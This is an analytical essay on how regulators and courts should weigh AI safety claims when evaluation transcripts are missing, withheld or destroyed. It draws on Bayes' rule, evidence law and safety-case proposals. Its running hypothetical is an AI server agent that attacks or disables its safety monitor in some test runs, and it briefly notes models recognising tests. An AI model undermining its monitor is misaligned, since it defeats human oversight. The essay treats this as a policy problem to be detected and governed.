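Suppose the developer of the server agent reports no attacks on the monitor in 200 simulated runs and publishes every transcript. A hospital then tests the agent 200 times on its own systems and finds 6 attacks, or 3%. It can't publish the transcripts because they contain patient records. If a regulator gave the tests equal weight, the average rate would be 1.5%. If it gave the hospital's test a quarter of the weight because the transcripts were unavailable, the average would be

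$$\frac{1 \times 0\% + 0.25 \times 3\%}{1.25} = 0.6\%$$

The discount cuts the estimate by more than half, even though the hospital's test is probably closer to real use. If the results were reversed, with 6 attacks in the published simulation and none at the hospital, the same discount would raise the estimate from 1.5% to 2.4%. A rule that treats all missing records alike can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on which test lacks its record.

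Discounting every claim that lacks a record could reward a developer for deleting evidence. The former engineer who remembers the agent attacking the monitor in the excluded runs has no transcripts, because the company controlled them. If a regulator disregarded all claims without records, the company would weaken the engineer's warning by deleting the transcripts. The developer's reassuring 3% would count for less too, but the company might give up a weak claim to discredit a damaging one.

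There are good reasons to demand more evidence for a reassuring result than for an alarming one. The developer usually runs the test, controls the record and benefits if people believe the model is safe. It can also save the transcripts cheaply. Someone who reports a danger may be an employee, a customer or an outside researcher with no access to the company's files. A developer has less reason to invent an alarming result about its own model, although a claim about powerful capabilities can also serve as advertising.

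The consequences of being wrong also differ. If a regulator accepts a false reassurance, the developer may release an agent that disables safety equipment, whereas ordering another test because of a false warning loses the developer some time and money. This difference is a reason to investigate an unrecorded warning, but it doesn't justify banning the model on that warning alone.

A critic could reply that evidence should count according to its reliability, whatever it concludes. The objection is sound but limited. Warnings can be mistaken or dishonest. A competitor might invent one to delay a rival's release, and a company that sells monitoring software might exaggerate how often agents need monitoring. If that company ran the tests itself and won't share the transcripts, a regulator should be as skeptical of its warning as of a developer's reassurance.

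Regulators should therefore ask who could have kept the record, why it is unavailable and who gains from the claim. The hospital has a good reason to keep its transcripts from the public, but it could let an auditor read them on its premises. The software company doesn't have that reason if its tests used simulated servers. In either case, the regulator could order a new test of the agent under similar conditions.

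## How much a missing record should count against a safety claim

After a regulator learns why a record is missing, it still has to decide how much less to believe the safety claim. Every missing record leaves the claim without the support the record would have given it, but only some missing records are also evidence that the claim is wrong. The regulator therefore needs to assess the two effects separately.

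Suppose developers publish 1,000 safety claims, such as "the behavior occurred in about 3% of runs," and 800 of them are sound, meaning that a complete record would support them. A reader who knows only this should be 80% confident in any one claim. An auditor then reads all 1,000 records and approves 95% of the sound claims and 20% of the unsound ones, or 760 sound claims and 40 unsound ones. An approved claim is therefore 95% likely to be sound. A claim without a record can't be checked this way, so confidence in it stays at 80%, even if the record was lost by accident, as in a flood.

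### When absence is evidence

Whether confidence should fall below 80% depends on how often records are missing for sound claims and for unsound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, combines these rates with the starting confidence. If *S* means that the claim is sound and *M* that its record is missing, then

$$P(S \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(M \mid S)\,P(S) + P(M \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

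where the vertical bar means "given." The rates in the following examples are invented. If records are missing for 10% of sound claims and 40% of unsound ones, the result is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.08}{0.16} = 50\%$$

80 of the 800 sound claims and 80 of the 200 unsound ones lack a record, so a claim without a record is equally likely to be sound or unsound.

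Now suppose almost everyone keeps poor records, and they are missing for 50% of sound claims and 55% of unsound ones:

$$\frac{0.50 \times 0.80}{0.50 \times 0.80 + 0.55 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.40}{0.51} \approx 78\%$$

Confidence hardly moves, because a missing record is almost as common among honest, competent developers as among the rest.

Finally, suppose the law requires developers to keep their records and most of them comply. Records are now missing for only 2% of sound claims but still for 30% of unsound ones:

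$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.80}{0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.016}{0.076} \approx 21\%$$

The duty makes a missing record stronger evidence against a safety claim because it affects developers with sound and unsound claims differently. Developers with sound claims have little reason to breach it, so records rarely go missing for innocent reasons. Some developers with unsound claims will breach it because the records would expose them. Compared with the first example, the duty cuts missing records by four-fifths among sound claims but by only a quarter among unsound ones. If developers widely ignored the duty, a missing record would be weak evidence against a claim.

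Conditions in the United States are probably closest to the second example. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit crucial context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and their level of access to the model. That finding concers reporting rather than storage, but the state AI laws also do not require developers to keep transcripts. For now, an American developer's missing transcripts should therefore lower confidence in its safety claim only slightly.

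Knowing why a record is missing can change the result. If a developer deletes all transcripts after a year, sound and unsound claims lose their records at the same rate, so confidence stays at 80%. Even where confidence in the published claim falls to 21%, the calculation can't show whether the true rate in the server test is 4% or 13%.

### No inference without intent

Under Rule 37(e), only deliberate destruction justifies an adverse inference, on the theory that a careless loss gives no clue to what the file contained. *Liability for Uncertainty* (Porat and Stein, 1997) supports the same limit on the inference but argues for other remedies for careless losses.

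Even deliberate suppression suggests only that a party expected the evidence to hurt its case, which doesn't show that the party should lose. Nance (1991), in *Missing Evidence*, points out that a party who deserves to win may hide evidence because it fears that the court will get the case wrong. The party may also have an unrelated motive. For example, a developer might delete transcripts in which its agent behaved perfectly because they also reveal an embarrassing security lapse.

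This position is persuasive about what a lost record contained, but it doesn't account for the quality of the evaluation. A developer that carelessly loses 200 transcripts may have been just as careless in excluding crashed runs or checking its grader. If careless developers lose more records and make more mistakes, a missing record should lower confidence in the 3% figure even though nobody meant to hide anything. It would not justify concluding that the true rate was higher, since careless errors could have made the figure either too high or too low.

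### No credit for an unsupported claim

A stricter approach treats a claim without a record as if the developer had never made it. If the system card had raised a reader's confidence that the agent was safe from 60% to 80%, the reader would go back to 60%. The FTC's substantiation rule and Miyakawa's journal policy work roughly this way. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* comes close to this position. It argues that companies test their models in ways that underestimate what the models can do, and don't share enough information for outsiders "to tell how bad this is."

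A summary has some value even without its record, since a developer that publishes a false figure risks a penalty. But Nance's account of the rules on documents in court offers a reason to ask for the record anyway. A court will ordinarily refuse to hear a witness describe a document's contents when the party relying on it could produce the document itself. The description may be accurate, but refusing it gives the party a reason to produce better evidence. The court makes an exception if the party can't reasonably be expected to produce the original.

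The same reasoning supports ignoring a figure in a system card while the developer has the transcripts but won't show them to anyone. It also supports an exception when the transcripts have lawfully expired, at least if an outside auditor checked them before they expired. The rule should apply only to claims by whoever controlled the record. Otherwise it would discard sound warnings along with unsupported reassurances, which was a main objection to the EPA rule.

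### A presumption against the developer

Courts have long presumed facts against people who withhold evidence. Porat and Stein cite the 1722 English case *Armory v. Delamirie*, in which a goldsmith wrongfully kept a jewel from another person's ring. The court told jurors to assume that the missing jewel had the highest value it could have had.

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report to the European Commission by the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, proposed a logging duty for manufacturers. They would have to build logging into a product if it was proportionate and the logs were typically essential for finding out whether one of the product's risks had caused harm. If the logs didn't exist, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, a court would presume whatever fact the logs would have been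 used to prove.

In one of the report's examples, two self-driving cars normally exchange signals to decide which enters a lane first. They crash, and the operator of one refuses to hand over its log. The court presumes that this car signaled the other to go ahead and then went first. If the car had never logged the signals, its operator would still face the presumption but could recover the damages from the manufacturer. The experts would not require logging in a talking doll, because recording a child's conversations would do more harm than good.

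The proposal covers logs of products in use, so a legislature would have to extend it to safety tests. It would then cover more than Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive probably does, because it applies even when nobody made the record. But each presumption would be narrow. If the developer of the server agent had a duty to keep the 16 crashed transcripts and didn't, a court could presume that the agent attacked the monitor in all 16. Adding the 6 counted attacks gives 22 in 200, or 11%. The customer would still need evidence that the agent attacked the monitor on the customer's own server.

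Porat and Stein propose a milder rule for careless losses. A defendant who negligently deprives the other side of evidence would lose the case if the remaining evidence is evenly balanced. Ordinarily the claimant loses in that situation, so a defendant has no incentive to look after records that might hurt its case. The rule would not apply to losses the defendant could not reasonably have anticipated.

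A broad definition of evidential damage includes evidence that never came into existence. Stein (2014), in *Judicial Opinions*, gives the example of a neurologist who negligently misdiagnosed a patient who became quadriplegic and died. A correct diagnosis would have reduced the patient's risk and removed the uncertainty about what caused the death. Stein argues that the neurologist should therefore have to prove that his mistake did not cause the death. A developer that fails to log a safety test it had a duty to log creates similar uncertainty, even if it destroys no records.

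Nance, in *Evidentiary Foul Play*, objects to asking jurors to punish misconduct through how they decide the facts. Adverse inferences drawn this way are ambiguous and can prejudice a jury, and he thinks it is the judge's job to police the parties' conduct before trial. In *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences* (2010), he would have judges order a separate payment or treat a particular issue as settled. His objections are a good reason for a legislature to spell out what a presumption covers and what the developer must do to rebut it.

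### Proof of safety before deployment

Several writers on AI safety would avoid presumptions by making the developer prove its case from the start. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to present evidence that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly proposes that governments decide how much risk is acceptable and developers show that they meet the standard. A missing record would then leave a gap in the developer's case, and the regulator would not have to infer anything from the record's absence.

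Supporters of making developers prove safety argue that the requirement gives developers a reason to keep good records. If outside evaluators instead have to find a danger before anyone can stop a release, an unsuccessful search counts in the developer's favor, even when the evaluators had only a week or the model recognized the test. The developer then benefits from showing evaluators as little as possible.

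*Safety Cases* (2024) describes the form such proof could take. A safety case, a method used in six British industries, is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. For AI, the argument might be that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that outside controls would contain it, that it can be trusted to behave, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A missing record would matter only as far as the argument relied on it, so the developer that lost its server transcripts could still argue that its customers keep the monitor on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach.

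The duty to prove safety also affects when developers need to start keeping records. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) advises them to start gathering documentation when they plan a training run, and to commit to not deploying future generations of systems until a safety case has passed internal review. With internal review alone, the company judges its own evidence, so the regulator's thresholds in *Affirmative safety* also seem necessary.

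Critics reply that nobody knows how to prove an advanced model safe, so the requirement could amount to a ban. It might also hold back careful developers while less careful ones carry on elsewhere. Drug regulators, a common model for such schemes, have drawn criticism for keeping useful medicines from patients. Supporters answer that they want evidence that meets a stated threshold, not certainty. That answer works only if a good developer can meet the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* concedes that safety cases for general-purpose models may be difficult because the models' capabilities interact and depend on where people use the models.

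### How the positions treat the five reasons

The table applies each position to the missing transcripts from the server test.

| Why the transcripts are missing | Inference only with intent | No credit | Rebuttable presumption | Proof before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never made | No inference | The 3% figure gets no weight | Applies if the developer had a duty to log | The developer needs a new test or other evidence |
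| Lawfully expired | No inference | No weight, unless an outsider had checked them | Does not apply | The developer needs a new test or other evidence |
| Destroyed | Inference if the aim was to hide them | No weight | Applies if the developer was at fault | As above, and the regulator has reason to doubt the rest of the case |
| Withheld | Inference if there is no good reason | No weight until an outsider can read them | Applies if the refusal is unjustified | Release waits for the transcripts or other evidence |
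| Altered | Inference if the aim was to mislead | No weight, unless the originals survive | Applies to the altered parts | As for destroyed transcripts |

Disagreement is widest over records that were never made. Under a rule that requires intent, they count against a safety claim only if the developer stopped logging in order to leave no evidence, which would be hard to prove.

### Three decisions

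The best response also depends on the cost of being wrong. Porat and Stein reproduce a formula by the legal scholar John Kaplan for deciding lawsuits, which also works for other decisions. For the release of a model, let *P* be the probability that its safety claim is sound, $L_d$ the loss from delaying the model if the claim is sound, and $L_r$ the loss from releasing it if the claim is unsound. A regulator should permit release when

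$$P > \frac{1}{1 + L_d / L_r}$$

The threshold is 50% if a mistaken release and a mistaken delay would cause equal losses, and 90% if the mistaken release would cause nine times the loss.

At a threshold of 90%, even the starting confidence of 80% is too low. The developer needs an audited record, which raises confidence to 95%, or equally strong evidence. The regulator can refuse permission without deciding whether the missing record is suspicious, so it makes sense to require proof of safety for high-risk models. This treats a developer whose transcripts lawfully expired the same as one that shredded them, but the honest developer can usually repeat the test. For a minor update with a threshold of 50%, the 78% confidence from the poor record-keeping example would be enough.

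Less is at stake when a journalist, a researcher or a standards body decides whether to repeat a published claim. They can leave out the 3% figure or label it unverified without accusing the developer of anything. Giving the claim no credit is proportionate here, because it does little harm to an honest developer, who can reverse it by letting an outsider read the record.

Damages claims are harder to decide, because disregarding the developer's figure does not prove the customer's case. Civil courts ordinarily treat a wrongful loss to either side as equally bad, which is why the customer needs a probability above 50%. If the developer destroyed the transcripts to keep them from the customer, an adverse inference is appropriate. If it carelessly broke a duty to keep them, Porat and Stein's rule of shifting the burden of persuasion to the developer seems fairer, since the customer would win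 at exactly 50% but still lose at 45%. Courts have sometimes done this, as in a 1994 Alaska decision, cited by Porat and Stein, which held that a negligent breach of a duty to keep medical records justified shifting the burden in a malpractice case. A record that expired lawfully should not affect who bears the burden.

### How developers would respond

Any rule about missing records will also affect which records developers make. Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, argues that trials should be judged as part of the system through which law influences everyday behavior, and not only as a way to find out what happened. By that standard, a rule that draws inferences only from lost records has a serious flaw, because a developer can avoid it by turning off its logs.

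Courts have trouble correcting for missing records on their own. Nance observes that courts are reluctant to tell parties how much to spend on creating evidence, which conflicts with their suspicion of parties who let information disappear. Routine deletion can have the same effect as never making a record. Cen and colleagues describe a Canadian immigration case in which officers used a program called Chinook to display applications in spreadsheets. The government deleted the spreadsheets daily, so the rejected applicant could not examine how the program had presented her file. A legislature can prevent this by requiring logs and attaching consequences to their absence, as the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed.

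A presumption may still be too weak to make a developer hand over a very damaging record. Suppose producing its transcripts would make the developer certain to lose a $10 million lawsuit. If it refuses and the presumption gives the customer a 70% chance of winning, its expected loss is $7 million, so refusing saves it $3 million on average. Porat and Stein make the same point about shifting the burden of proof, since a party that produces clearly unfavorable evidence is certain to lose, while one that withholds it and bears the burden will only probably lose. A separate fine of more than $3 million would remove the advantage in this example. If the developer could hide the transcripts' existence, the fine would have to be larger to allow for the chance that nobody finds out.

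The burden on developers can also be too broad. Porat and Stein warn that if every ambiguity counts against one side, even an honest party will hold back evidence that is open to interpretation. In the server test, that evidence would include the 4 runs in which an employee decided that the agent had only restarted the monitor. A developer should be able to produce those transcripts without a court presuming the worst about them. The presumption should therefore apply only to missing records, and the court should weigh ambiguous ones in the ordinary way.

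Heavy penalties can also discourage testing. Suppose an optional test has a 5% chance of revealing a problem, and the record of that problem would add $20 million to the developer's liability if someone later sued. The test then has an expected legal cost of $1 million, which the developer can avoid by not running it. Requiring proof of safety before deployment addresses this better than a presumption does, because a developer that skips a test has less evidence to offer.

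The same fear can stop employees from writing down their doubts. A note saying "the grader looks broken" is useful, but it could look terrible to a jury. An engineer whose company is worried about lawsuits may raise the problem by phone instead, and nobody will be able to check later whether it was fixed. A retention duty could reduce this risk by focusing on what the harness saves automatically, along with changed verdicts and the reasons for them, and excluding drafts and casual messages unless a lawsuit or investigation requires them. Courts could also count a note in the developer's favor if it shows that an engineer found a fault and the company then corrected it.
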